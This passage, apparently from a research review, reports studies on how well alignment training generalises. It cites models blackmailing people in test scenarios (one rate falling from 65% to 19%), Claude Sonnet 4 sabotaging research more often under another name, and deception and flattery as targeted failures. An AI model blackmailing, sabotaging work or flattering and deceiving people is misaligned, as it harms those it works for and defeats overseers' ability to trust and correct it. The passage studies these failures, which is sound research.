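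The advice data also carried over better to other situations. In those examples the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice, so they look quite unlike the tests. The model trained on them did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, while training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on such held-out measures. Direct training can therefore make a test less useful, because it lowers the misbehaviour score without fixing the wider problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways.

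Changing the model's predictions about how AI characters behave also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a much easier test of durability than He and colleagues' retraining on bad examples.

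In one of their tests, a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have changed how it plays Claude more than how it plays AI characters in general, which suggests why corrections can be narrow.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) similarly writes of Anthropic's more recent work that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report better results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn conversations, and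 on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each agent had to improve several safety benchmarks at once, which probably favoured broad corrections. However, these results cover only the best methods the agents found. Public benchmarks also already measure these failures, whereas Kutasov and colleagues worry most about misbehaviour in situations nobody has thought to test.
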